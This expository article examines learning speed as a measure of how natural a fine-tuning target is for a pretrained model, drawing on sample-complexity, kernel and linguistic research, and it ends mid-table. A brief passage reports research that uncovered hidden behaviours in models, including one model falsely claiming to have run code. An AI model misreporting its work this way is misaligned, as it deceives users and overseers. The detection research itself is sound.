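# Learning speed as a measure of how natural a training target is for a pretrained model

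## Turning a learning curve into a measure of how natural a target is

Developers train a large language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, they train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In *fine-tuning*, they train it further on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose, such as sorting legal documents or answering questions in a friendly tone. The *target* is the behavior, concept, rule or goal they want the smaller dataset to teach.

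Models learn some targets far faster than others. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks from medicine, law, finance and other fields, using 50 to 5,000 examples per task. Accuracy on some tasks rose with only 50 examples, while on others it hardly changed at the smaller sizes and then climbed steeply. Accuracy before fine-tuning was a poor predictor of which would happen, since tasks with similar starting scores had very different curves.

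This variation suggests a measurement in which researchers train the same pretrained model on different targets and compare how fast it learns each one. They keep the training method the same, including settings such as the learning rate, which can change the result. If the model learns one target from 30 examples and another from 3,000, the first is presumably closer to what it learned in pretraining. The *naturalness* of a target is how well it fits what a given model already represents and tends to learn, so it is always relative to that model. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a study of models learning medical terms and their catalogue identifiers, shows this for single facts, since one model can start with partial knowledge of a term that is unknown to another.

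Part of the interest comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A forum post, *alignment targets and the natural abstraction hypothesis*, explains why with a thought experiment. Suppose someone wants an AI system to keep at least one human alive, and the system has no concept of a human but does have concepts of feathers and of walking on two legs. The goal becomes "keep a featherless biped alive", but a plucked chicken satisfies that, so someone must add an exception for chickens, and presumably more exceptions later. The description ends up longer than it would be if the system shared the human concept. The post imagines editing goals directly, with very good tools for reading a model's internals. Counting training examples is a cruder substitute, and it requires the extra assumption that a model needs few examples to learn a target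 with a short description in its own concepts.

### From the curve to a number

The measure starts from a *learning curve*, which plots performance on held-out test items against the amount of training. The model must never train on these items, because it can score perfectly on its training items by memorizing them. The curve should also average over several runs with different random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes chance choices such as which examples are drawn and in what order, and one lucky draw of ten examples can make a hard target look easy. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) defines the curve as a learner's expected error on new data after training on *n* randomly drawn examples, and estimates it by repeating the training on different splits of the data. It distinguishes this curve from plots of performance against training iterations, which are also called learning curves.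 Studies of fine-tuning use both.

The most direct score is *sample complexity at a threshold*, the smallest number of training examples that brings the model to a stated level of performance. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, gave it a precise form. Let L(n) be the expected loss on new data after training on n examples, where loss is a penalty that shrinks as the model puts more probability on the right answer. Then the ε sample complexity is

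SC(ε) = min { n : L(n) ≤ ε }

The measure is the smallest number of examples, n, that brings the loss down to ε, a threshold chosen to count as having learned the task. On a plot of loss against data, this is a horizontal slice, which finds where the curve meets a line at height ε. The more common practice is a vertical slice, which fixes n at, say, 100 examples and compares losses or accuracies there. A vertical slice always ranks the candidate targets, even when performance on all of them is still very poor at 100 examples. In that case, a horizontal slice can report "more than 100" for each target and leave the ranking undecided.

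Whitney and colleagues showed with images of handwritten digits that the ranking of inputs can depend on the amount of training data. They trained small classifiers on three kinds of input: raw pixels, features from a network trained on photographs, and compressed codes from an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them). With 60 labeled digits, the autoencoder's codes gave the lowest loss, 0.70 against 0.88 for the photograph features and 1.54 for the pixels. With 31,936 digits they gave the highest, 0.13 against 0.05 and 0.10, so anyone who stopped at 60 would have picked the input that ended up worst. With ε set to 0.1, the sample complexity after 60 digits was correctly given as "more than 60" for all three. With the larger set, it was 3,395 for the photograph features and 31,936 for the pixels, while the autoencoder's codes had still not reached a loss of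 0.1.

That experiment held the task fixed and varied the representation, whereas measuring naturalness means holding the model fixed and varying the target. The same formula applies, but the threshold is harder to choose because a loss of 0.1 on one target need not mean what it means on another. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) met this problem in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, with four commercial datasets whose examples differed roughly twentyfold in length. The amount of text in a dataset explained about 60 percent of the variation in final loss, and the loss before fine-tuning explained almost none, so they compared improvements over the starting model instead of raw losses. Accuracy is also hard to compare across targets. A score of 75 percent is halfway between guessing and perfection on a yes-or-no target, but very far above guessing on a target with 45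 possible labels.

A measure closely related to sample complexity is the number of *gradient steps* the model needs to reach the threshold. A gradient step is one update of the model's weights, computed from one batch of examples, some of which the model may have seen before.

Both counts throw away everything about the curve except the place where it meets the line. The *area under the curve* keeps the rest. Je and Raffel rescale accuracy so that 0 is the model's score before fine-tuning and 1 is the best score attainable (human-level performance, or the best they observed if that was higher), and then average the rescaled accuracy f(n) over all data sizes up to N = 5,000:

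AUC = (1/N) Σ f(n)

A value near 1 means that the model learned nearly everything from the first few examples. *oLMpics* (Talmor, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) uses a version that gives more weight to small training sets, on the reasoning that performance after little training reflects what the model encoded beforehand.

The last score, *online codelength* (or prequential codelength), comes from the theory of data compression. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, explain it with two people. Alice has a list of inputs and their labels. Bob has only the inputs, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. Both start with identical copies of a model. Alice encodes the first label using the model's prediction, which costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Bob decodes it,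 both of them train their copies on that example in exactly the same way, and they move on to the next label. The total is

codelength = − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, after training on examples 1 to i − 1)

Encoding a yes-or-no label takes 1 bit when the model gives both answers equal probability, 0.15 bits when it gives the correct label 90 percent, and about 0.014 bits at 99 percent. If the model learns a target early, the rest of the labels therefore take few bits to encode. The expected total is the area under the loss curve. In practice, Voita and Titov send the labels in growing blocks to avoid retraining the model after every example. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, applied the method to deep networks and compressed the labels of a standard set of handwritten digits to 4.1 kilobits, about 2 percent of their uncompressed length.

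Codelength can separate targets that final accuracy cannot. Voita and Titov trained small classifiers on the internal representations of ELMo, a language model from 2018, to predict either each word's part of speech or a tag assigned to the word at random. The random tags are a *control target*, which shows what fitting alone can achieve. On the model's lowest layer, the classifier was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 percent) than on the real ones (93.7 percent). Yet the random tags took 302 kilobits to encode and the real ones 173. One layer up, the codelengths were 515 and 96 kilobits. Across ten classifier designs on the lowest layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The model was frozen while the classifiers were trained, so the result shows what codelength can detect but not how full fine-tuning would behave.

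Codelength also has a weakness. If even the best predictor makes some errors, every new label adds to the codelength, which grows without limit as the dataset does. Whitney and colleagues therefore count only the loss above ε, while *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) subtracts the codelength the final model would need for the same number of new examples. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) use a less closely related measure that doesn't involve a learning curve. They measure the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance with access to the pretrained model.

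### A hundred examples ten times, or a thousand once

If each gradient step uses one example, ten passes over 100 examples and one pass over 1,000 both take 1,000 steps, but the 1,000 examples contain up to ten times as much evidence about the target. Many wrong rules agree with the right one on 100 examples, and another pass over those examples eliminates none of them, though it does give the model another chance to memorize. The number of examples measures how much evidence the model needs to settle on a target, while the number of steps measures how much adjustment it needs to act on that evidence.

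*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) analyzes the effect of repeating data in a simple case, linear regression, which fits a straight-line relation. It compares K passes over N examples with one pass over a larger set of fresh examples. When K is much smaller than the logarithm of N, the repeated passes work about as well as nearly K times as much fresh data. When K is large compared with log N, that multiplier levels off at around the order of log N. The logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so ten passes over 100 examples should be less effective than one pass over 1,000 fresh ones.

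Language models do not follow this neatly. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained Olmo3-7B on long worked answers, always for the same number of updates. Training on 400 answers 128 times beat training on 51,200 answers once by 12 to 26 percentage points on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Part of the difference is that models trained for a single pass finished only 24 percent of their answers before the length limit, against 89 percent after 32 passes, and an unfinished answer scores nothing. O'Neill and colleagues found the opposite on business tasks. They compared runs with the same total of examples multiplied by passes, such as one pass over 10,000 examples and two passes over 5,000. The larger set gave a lower loss on held-out data in all 12 comparisons, by 16 percent on average.

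The two results conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different things. In the experiments of Kopiczko and colleagues, loss on held-out answers kept rising while test scores improved. Similarly, O'Neill and colleagues found that loss was lowest at about two passes and then rose, while output quality, as scored by an automated judge, held steady or improved through eight. Counting steps to a loss threshold could therefore rank the same two targets in the opposite order from counting steps to an accuracy threshold. A learning-speed claim is hard to interpret if it gives only one count, or is made without specifying what the vertical axis measures.

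### Curves that cross

Even with all of that settled, the ranking can depend on where the threshold goes. Here is a constructed example, with accuracies on two yes-or-no targets for the same model:

| Training examples | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 60% | 75% | 82% | 85% | 86% |
| Target B | 50% | 60% | 80% | 92% | 97% |

Which target looks more natural depends on the threshold. At 75 percent, A needs 30 examples and B needs 100, so A looks more natural. At 80 percent they tie. At 90 percent, B looks more natural because it needs 300 examples, while A is still below the threshold at 1,000. Comparing the targets at a fixed number of examples has the same problem, since A leads at 100 examples and B leads at 300.

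Using the area under the curve involves the same choice in another form, because the ranking of A and B depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. On a linear axis, where the range from 300 to 1,000 examples takes up most of the width, the average height between 10 and 1,000 examples is 84.2 percent for A and 90.3 percent for B. On a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width, the averages are 78.9 percent for A and 76.6 percent for B. Je and Raffel define their score as a plain average but compute it on a logarithmic axis, because most of the change happens at small sizes. A logarithmic axis is also sensible for measuring naturalness, as long as readers are told that it was a choice.

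It may also be a mistake to insist that one target is more natural than the other. Accuracy on A rises quickly and then plateaus, as one would expect if the model already had a concept that overlaps with A without matching it. The model would then get most cases right immediately and the rest wrong for a long time. Accuracy on B starts at chance and ends up nearly perfect. Summarizing each curve with a single number would hide this difference.

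Real learning curves do not always improve steadily. Yan and colleagues examined curves for 265 spreadsheet-style datasets and found that about 14 percent were significantly ill-behaved, meaning that error rose at some point as data was added or the gains did not taper off as usual. For multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, the share was 28 percent. Those figures do not carry over to language models, but such dips matter for methods that look for the point where a curve crosses a threshold. Whitney and colleagues search for that point efficiently by assuming that more data never hurts, and Je and Raffel replace any dip with the best earlier score. If a curve passes the threshold at 100 examples but drops below it at 200, 100 is a generous estimate of how few examples the model needs.

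### What a low count can mean

When the curves are clean and one target clearly needs fewer examples, the model may already have the concept, but there are at least two other possible explanations.

A model can also learn a target quickly because the rule is short. A developer who trains a model to end every reply with the word "marigold" will probably need very few examples, even though the habit is arbitrary and no model is likely to have it beforehand, because the same word goes in the same place whatever the user asked. The rule "object when the user's plan would harm a third party" would run to many pages if it were spelled out in words and phrases to look for, and it would still get some cases wrong. If a model learns that rule from 50 examples and then applies it to kinds of harm that none of them contained, the examples cannot have supplied the whole boundary, and most of it must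 have come from pretraining. In the terms of the featherless biped example, the harm rule is short only for a model that has the concept of harm, whereas the marigold rule is short in almost any vocabulary.

Shuffled labels can't distinguish a natural target from an arbitrary rule that is equally short. They follow no short rule at all, so learning the target faster than shuffled labels shows only that the target has some regularity. A better baseline is an arbitrary rule about as short as the target. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) came close to this comparison in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma3-27b-it on expressions of distress, which the model is known to produce in long conversations, and on two habits they had no reason to expect of it: answering English questions in Greek, and mentioning birds in almost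 every sentence. They trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, and updated only a random fraction of it. Updating 5 percent of the adapter produced distress about as strongly as updating all of it, while the two arbitrary habits needed at least 25 percent. When the whole adapter could change, the difference disappeared. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore be too powerful to reveal the difference, because it also learns short arbitrary rules quickly.

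The exact percentages are uncertain, since elsewhere in the same paper distress needs 15 to 25 percent. A second test showed a clearer gap. With 5 percent of the adapter, the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reached 64 percent of its full-training score on falsely claiming to have run code, a habit that an earlier search had found in it, and zero on lashing out at users or recommending hard drugs. Those two are weaker controls than Greek and birds because developers usually train models against such conduct, which may have made them harder to learn than behaviors the model merely lacked. Kane and colleagues tried few behaviors and did not establish how often the method gives false alarms or misses.

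The remaining reason for a low count is a test that can't distinguish the target from a simpler rule. Suppose the target is "write formally when the user writes formally" and every test message is formal. A model that has learned to write formally to everyone will score 100 percent, perhaps after five examples, and will seem to have learned the target. Adding casual messages to the test set would reveal the error. The general remedy is to include items on which the intended rule and simpler alternatives give different answers, and to count how many examples the model needs to get those items right.

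## Why a learner picks up some targets faster than others

A model may learn a target quickly because it already has the concept or because the rule is short. In both cases, the usual explanation is that the learner favored that target before it saw any examples. The Occam bound makes this idea precise by converting a prior preference for a rule into a number of examples that is enough to learn it. For kernel regression, a much simpler learner than a language model, theorists can go further and calculate the whole learning curve.

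### The Occam bound

Suppose that someone gives every possible rule h a prior probability P(h) before seeing any data, and that these probabilities add up to 1. The learner then sees n examples, which come independently from the same source as the test cases. The Occam bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all n examples has an error rate of at most

(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / n

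The proof is short, and Langford (2005) gives it for a more general version of the bound in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*. A rule with error rate ε gets n independent examples all right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn), so a bad rule becomes very unlikely to fit the data by luck as n grows. Because any of the many bad rules could get lucky, the proof divides the total allowed probability of failure, δ, among all the rules in proportion to their priors, which gives rule h a share of δP(h). Setting e^(−εn) equal to δP(h) and solving for ε gives the bound.

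With δ = 0.05 and a tolerated error rate of 5 percent, a rule with a prior of 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand, needs (6.93 + 3.00)/0.05, or about 199 examples. A rule with a prior of 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, needs about 615. The second rule is about a billion times less probable but needs only about three times as many examples, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the prior. Each halving of the prior adds about 14 examples.

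The logarithm also connects priors to description length. Langford points out that any code for writing down rules defines a prior, in which a rule that takes 10 bits to write gets a probability of 2⁻¹⁰. In the featherless biped example, a system that has the concept of a human can write the goal in fewer bits, so fewer examples are guaranteed to be enough. Any prior is allowed as long as it is chosen before seeing the data, but according to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), one that correctly reflects the true data distribution gives tighter bounds. Pretraining can be thought of as supplying such a prior, although there is no practical way to look up P(h) for a language model.

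The bound gives a number of examples that is enough, which may be far more than the learner needs, so a low prior does not imply slow learning. Langford mentions the extreme case in which all the rules under consideration make the same predictions. The priors then make no difference, and 60 examples are enough for both the 2⁻¹⁰ rule and the 2⁻⁴⁰ rule. A researcher who sees a model learn a target from 60 examples therefore cannot conclude from the bound that the target had a high prior.

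Conversely, slow learning implies a low prior only if the learner always picks the most probable rule that fits the data. Gradient training does not do this if the prior is based on program length. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) labeled 100-bit strings by whether the number of ones in ten particular positions was odd. The program for this rule is so short that, after 100,000 examples, the bound guarantees over 99 percent accuracy for a learner that picks the shortest program that fits. A small transformer fitted all 100,000 training strings but scored 50.7 percent on new ones. The bound still holds, because the network had learned a different rule that fits the training strings, presumably one with a very long program.

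Fine-tuning pretrained models of 1 to 2 billion parameters also left them near chance. But when Singhal and colleagues had GPT-5-Thinking write candidate programs and kept the one that did best on held-out examples, 200 examples were enough to recover the rule exactly. The models differ too much in size for a clean comparison, but the gap suggests that the number of examples needed depends on the training method as well as on the model and the target.

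### Kernel regression and its fixed budget

A *kernel* is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts the value at a new input by adding up that input's similarities to the training inputs, each multiplied by a weight chosen to fit the training labels. The label on one training input therefore strongly affects predictions for inputs that the kernel scores as similar to it.

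Some patterns of labels suit a kernel better than others. Consider a pattern that assigns a number to every possible input. If we replace each number with a sum of the numbers at all inputs, weighted by how similar each input is to the one being replaced and by how common it is, most patterns change shape. An *eigenfunction* keeps its shape and is only multiplied by a factor, its *eigenvalue*. The eigenvalue is large if the eigenfunction has similar values on similar inputs, and small if it flips back and forth between similar inputs, because its values then mostly cancel in the sum. Eigenfunctions are also called modes, and other targets are mixtures of modes.

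Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, define the *learnability* of a target as its overlap with the function that the learner ends up with, averaged over training sets. For a single mode, it is 0 when there are no data and 1 when the learner has fully learned the mode. They derive the formula

learnability of mode i = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ)

where λᵢ is the mode's eigenvalue and κ is a number, the same for every mode, that falls as the training set grows. A conservation law determines κ. Take a complete basis, meaning a set of mutually uncorrelated patterns from which one can build every target. The learnabilities of these patterns add up to at most n, the number of training examples. They add up to exactly n when the ridge is zero, the ridge being a penalty that keeps the learner from fitting its training labels exactly.

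Here is the formula applied to a kernel with only three modes and no ridge, with a mixed target added for comparison:

| Target | Eigenvalue | 1 example | 2 examples | 3 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Mode 2 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Mode 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Equal mix of modes 1 and 3 | | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1 |

The values for the three modes add up to 1 after one example and 2 after two, apart from rounding. Over half of the second example's contribution goes to mode 2, because the learner has nearly finished learning mode 1 and has barely started on mode 3.

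Now suppose a redesigned kernel gives mode 3 an eigenvalue of 1, making it as easy to learn as mode 1. After one example, the learnabilities are 0.46, 0.08 and 0.46. Mode 3's learnability has risen, and those of the other two modes have fallen. A kernel learner that is fast on some targets must therefore be slow on others. This result is related to the no-free-lunch objection to any ordering of targets meant to hold for all learners.

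The same budget explains why a short rule can be slow to learn. The parity of a whole string of d bits can be computed by a program that counts the ones and checks whether the total is odd, and this program hardly changes as d grows. For the kernels that correspond to ordinary fully connected networks, Simon and colleagues show that when d is odd, at least 2^(d−1) − 1 other parity patterns are at least as learnable as this one. With n examples, its share of the budget is therefore at most n/2^(d−1). To bring the mean squared error down to 0.25, where a constant guess of zero scores 1, the learner needs at least 512 examples for 11 bits and 524,288 for 21.

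The conservation law applies to kernel regression but not to every learner. The 1,024 parity patterns on ten bits form a complete basis, so a kernel learner with 199 examples has 199 units of learnability to divide among them, an average of 0.19 each. For a learner that considers only these patterns and picks one that fits, each pattern has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰, and by the Occam bound 199 examples are enough to learn any of them. However, this learner can never learn a target that mixes several patterns.

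### Alignment between a target and a kernel

Most real targets are mixtures of modes. In *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020) rank the modes from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest and define cumulative power as the share of a target that lies in the first mode, the first two, and so on. If two targets use the same inputs and one has higher cumulative power at every point in the ranking, that target also has lower error at every training size, measured as a fraction of its error with no data. Canatar et al. call the fit between a target and the top modes *task-model alignment*, which is probably the closest thing in this theory to naturalness.

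If neither of two targets is better aligned at every point, their learning curves can cross, like those of targets A and B in the previous section. In the table, the mixed target is ahead of mode 2 after one example and behind it after two. The first mode contains half of the mixed target and none of mode 2, but the first two modes together contain all of mode 2 and still only half of the mixed target.

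Canatar and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits. Kernel regression needed fewer examples to learn to tell 0s from 1s than to tell 8s from 9s, and the predicted learning curves closely matched the measured ones. The eigenvalues were very similar for the two tasks, but cumulative power rose faster for 0s and 1s. Canatar and colleagues call this explanation heuristic because the two tasks use different images. The theory justifies the comparison better when the inputs stay the same and only the labels change, which is also a good design for comparing targets in a language model.

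The theory also predicted the behavior of real networks, at least small ones. Simon and colleagues placed ten points on a circle and trained wide networks on each of the ten eigenfunctions. The learnabilities added up to approximately the number of training examples, while in kernel regression they added up to exactly that number. On artificial data and pairs of image classes, networks with 500 units per layer closely followed the predicted curves. In one experiment, the agreement was still good with only 20 units per layer.

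The conservation law has a rigorous proof, but the formula for individual modes depends on treating the kernel's features as Gaussian. Liu, Fokoue and colleagues (2026), in *On Kernel Eigen-Alignments of KRR*, think that assumption is probably false in practice. Their bound doesn't need it and still favors targets that align with the top modes.

### Does fine-tuning behave like kernel regression?

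Any neural network has a *neural tangent kernel*, which scores two inputs as similar if the same small changes to the weights would move the network's output on both. A pretrained model's kernel comes from pretraining, so one could in principle calculate how well a target aligns with it before any fine-tuning. But the theory assumes that the kernel stays fixed during training, as it does in an extremely wide network with suitable random starting weights. Fine-tuning a language model can change its internal features, and the kernel changes with them.

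Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) ran the main test in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters) on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label, and compared the results with regression on the model's own kernel. Kernel regression roughly matched fine-tuning on 10 or 12 of the tasks (different passages of the paper give different counts). With 16 examples per label, it scored 88.3 percent on classifying the sentiment of movie reviews, against 89.0 percent for fine-tuning, but only 56.0 percent on sorting questions by type, against 80.3 percent.

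A similar score does not prove that fine-tuning works in the same way, so two further checks tested whether the kernel stayed roughly fixed and whether a linear approximation around the pretrained weights could account for the improvement. Eight tasks consistently passed both checks, but the standard was lenient because the approximation had to recover only half of the improvement.

The kernel did much better when the prompt was worded as a fill-in-the-blank problem, with "It was" after a review and a choice between "great" and "terrible". For the question-sorting task, the prompt was only a colon, which Malladi and colleagues suggest gave the model too little information. They call a task "natural" if an infinitely wide pretrained model would already solve it with the given prompt, and they prove that fine-tuning on such a task behaves like kernel regression. This definition is stricter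 than calling a target natural because a model learns it quickly. The proof covers targets that pretraining has almost taught already, but a comparison of learning speeds must also include targets that require new features.

Researchers can push fine-tuning toward the kernel picture by penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) added such a penalty while training an adapter on RoBERTa-base. On movie-review sentiment, a fairly strong penalty reduced the gap between the model's outputs and the straight-line approximation from 2.79 to 2.30. Accuracy was almost unchanged, at 91.2 percent with the penalty and 91.6 percent without it. Weak penalties made the gap larger.

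They also tried to predict difficulty before training, using the ratio of the kernel's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, which they estimated from 32 examples. Across four datasets, a higher ratio went with lower accuracy. Four datasets are very few, and a more basic limitation of the ratio as a measure of naturalness is that it is calculated without labels, so it is the same for real labels and shuffled ones. Telling two targets apart on the same inputs would also require measuring how well each aligns with the kernel.

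*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what can happen when features are free to change, using diagonal linear networks, which are simple enough to solve mathematically. Depending on its starting weights, such a network may keep its pretrained features fixed, as a kernel learner does, or reuse and refine them. Refinement helps with targets that need only a few of the pretrained features, so the network could learn these targets from fewer examples than a fixed kernel would need.

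In this model, the relative size of the two layers' starting weights does not affect which function the network learns in pretraining, but it does affect how the network generalizes in fine-tuning. Two networks could therefore behave identically after pretraining and still learn the same new target at different speeds. Anguita and colleagues found that the same settings also affected generalization in image networks and small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, though they did not test large language models.

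## Quantifiers and impossible languages: does learning speed track what people find natural?

Linguists have debated learning speed as a measure of naturalness more fully than anyone else, partly because they can check it against the world's languages, which record the meanings and grammars that people use. They can test whether a neural network learns these faster than invented alternatives. In nearly all of this work, researchers train the networks from random weights instead of starting with a pretrained model. Fast learning therefore comes from the network's *inductive bias*, its tendency to settle on some rules before others, and not from concepts acquired in pretraining. This bias depends on the network's design, the training method and the form of the data.

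The networks are deliberately trained from scratch. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) points out that adults who meet an invented word such as "gleeb" in place of "every" or "most" may assume that it means something similar, in which case how fast they learn it depends partly on the language they already speak. A network with random weights has no earlier language to affect its learning, and it can train on far more examples than the few dozen possible in an experiment with people.

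### Monotone quantifiers

Words such as "some", "most" and "few" express *quantifiers*, which specify how many things, or what share of them, fit a description. If many Amsterdammers ride a heavy bike to work, then many ride a bike to work. The sentence stays true when a broader description replaces a narrower one, so "many" is *upward monotone*. If few Amsterdammers ride a bike to work, then few ride a heavy bike to work. This sentence stays true when a narrower description replaces a broader one, so "few" is *downward monotone*.

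The quantifier "at least 6 or at most 2" is not monotone. Said of the red dots in a picture, it is true when there are two, false when there are three, four or five, and true again when there are six. Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper proposed in 1981 that no language has a simple word for such a meaning. In their account, every simple quantifier word is either monotone or requires two monotone conditions to both hold, as "exactly three" requires "at least three" and "at most three".

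The *ease-of-learning hypothesis* explains such universals by the fact that meanings with the shared property would be easier to learn. It also assumes that languages have single words for easy meanings and use phrases for harder ones. A small learning advantage may be enough to produce this pattern. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe a simulation with 300 generations of small networks, each trained on the judgments of a network from the previous generation. The runs began with random quantifiers, which are almost never monotone, and under many settings ended with almost fully monotone ones.

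*Learnability and semantic universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2019) first tested the hypothesis by training LSTMs, networks that read their input one item at a time. The networks received a sequence of objects and a meaningless label, and had to predict whether the labeled quantifier was true of the objects. They were trained on "at least 4" and "at least 6 or at most 2" together. Over 30 runs, the paper measured how soon accuracy on unseen examples reached 95 percent and stayed there. The networks eventually learned both quantifiers, but they reliably learned "at least 4" sooner. The result was the same with "at most 3" in place of "at least 4".

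In both comparisons, "at least 6 or at most 2" has two cut-offs, while the quantifier it is compared with has one. This makes it longer as well as non-monotone, and we can't tell from a single pair whether length or non-monotonicity slowed the network down. A 2025 extension by Christopher Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld made it possible to separate the two. They generated a wide range of quantifiers by sampling formulas from a grammar, and scored each one by the area under its loss curve over a fixed amount of training. Because they used loss instead of accuracy, a small area means fast learning.

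They also gave each quantifier a degree of monotonicity between 0 and 1. To calculate it, they found the nearest monotone quantifier (for "between 3 and 5", it is "at least 3") and measured how much of the uncertainty about whether the original is true disappears when you know whether the monotone one is. "An even number of" scores about 0.001. The more monotone a quantifier was, the faster the networks tended to learn it.

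In *Cognitive Thermometers*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) used these data to compare learning speed with formula length as predictors of how monotone a quantifier is. Learning speed was a much better predictor. Adding it to formula length explained significantly more of the variation, while adding formula length to learning speed explained very little more. This makes it unlikely that the networks learned monotone quantifiers faster only because their formulas are shorter. However, a formula's length depends on which symbols are available, and lengths based on a different set of symbols might have predicted monotonicity better.

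### The thermometer and its settings

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik's main argument in *Cognitive Thermometers* is that a formula's length depends on the language someone chooses to write it in, so they prefer to measure a meaning's simplicity by how easily a neural network learns it. They compare the network to a thermometer that takes the "temperature" of every possible meaning, where warm means easy to learn. If the ease-of-learning hypothesis is right, the meanings that languages express in single words should be warm.

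Their clearest example is Boolean concepts, which are categories defined by combining yes-or-no features, such as "red and not square". Jacob Feldman reported in 2000 that the longer a concept's shortest formula is, the harder people find the concept to learn. Fausto Carcassi and Szymanik found a similar pattern in neural networks in 2022, but the strength of the correlation depended on which logical operators the formulas could use. Four yes-or-no features give 65,536 possible categories. With nine operators, no category needs a formula longer than eight symbols. With only "not both", some need 16, and with only "or" and "not", some need 35.

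The right operators may be hard to infer from how people learn. In simulations from 2023, Carcassi and Szymanik recovered the true set of operators from learning data in well under 1 percent of experiments.

Using a network avoids the choice of operators but not the choice of how to present the inputs. The latter seems to have mattered for another universal, *conservativity*. "Every" is conservative because one can check whether every student passed by looking only at the students, whereas checking whether *not only* students passed requires looking at everyone else too. Linguists have proposed that all simple quantifier words are conservative. Yet in the 2019 experiments, the networks learned conservative and non-conservative quantifiers equally fast. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik had expected this, and they later noted that their encoding treated the groups named by the noun and the verb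 phrase symmetrically, while people give the noun a special role.

Experiments with people give some support to this explanation. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report that adults learned "not all" better than "not only" when the new word appeared in a phrase such as "gleeb of the circles are red". An earlier experiment without the "of the" phrasing found no difference. They conclude that conservativity probably comes from how people build sentences and not from the difficulty of individual meanings. That may well be right, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because the hypothesis no longer covers a universal that the networks failed to predict.

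Other comparisons fit the hypothesis. Adults learned "at least 3" better than "an even number of". Networks learned "at least 3" faster than "the first 3", which depends on the order of the objects and which no language seems to express with a single quantifier word. Networks were also more accurate on artificial color vocabularies when each word covered a region of color space without dents or gaps, as color words in real languages generally do.

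Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik go further with their *ease-of-learning invariance thesis*. It holds that the order of difficulty of meanings is the same for all sufficiently general learners, even though they may need very different amounts of training, and that the universals of human language follow that order. If this were true, naturalness would hardly depend on the model, at least for word meanings, and a ranking measured on one network would hold for others. They found that quantifiers have much the same order of difficulty for LSTMs and transformers, the design behind current language models. This supports the thesis, but it covers only two types of network in one domain.

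Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik say that the thesis is false without a restriction, because no learner can be best at every target. The conservation law for kernel regression is an exact version of this trade-off. They therefore limit the thesis to "sufficiently natural" spaces of meanings, and they call defining such spaces the central problem of their program. The definition will have to be independent of the learners, because the thesis would be true by definition if a space counted as natural only when learners agreed about it.

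### Shuffled, reversed and miscounted English

The same method has been far more controversial for grammar than for word meanings. In a 2023 *New York Times* essay, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that systems such as ChatGPT learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages equally easily. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Mission*. They started with BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words of English text meant to resemble what a child might encounter. They altered the text in various ways and trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, from scratch on each version.

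The table applies their main alterations to a made-up sentence, "She reads old books at home". The experiments moved *tokens*, the units into which a language model divides text, which are often only parts of words.

| Version | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | at She books home old reads |
| Fixed shuffle | One arbitrary order for each sentence length | books home She at reads old |
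| Local shuffle | One arbitrary order within each group of 3, 5 or 10 | old She reads home books at |
| Even-odd | Every other token, then the ones left out | She old at reads books home |
| Partial reversal | Reverse everything after a marker, R | She reads R home at books old |
| Full reversal | Reverse everything, including the marker | home at books old R reads She |
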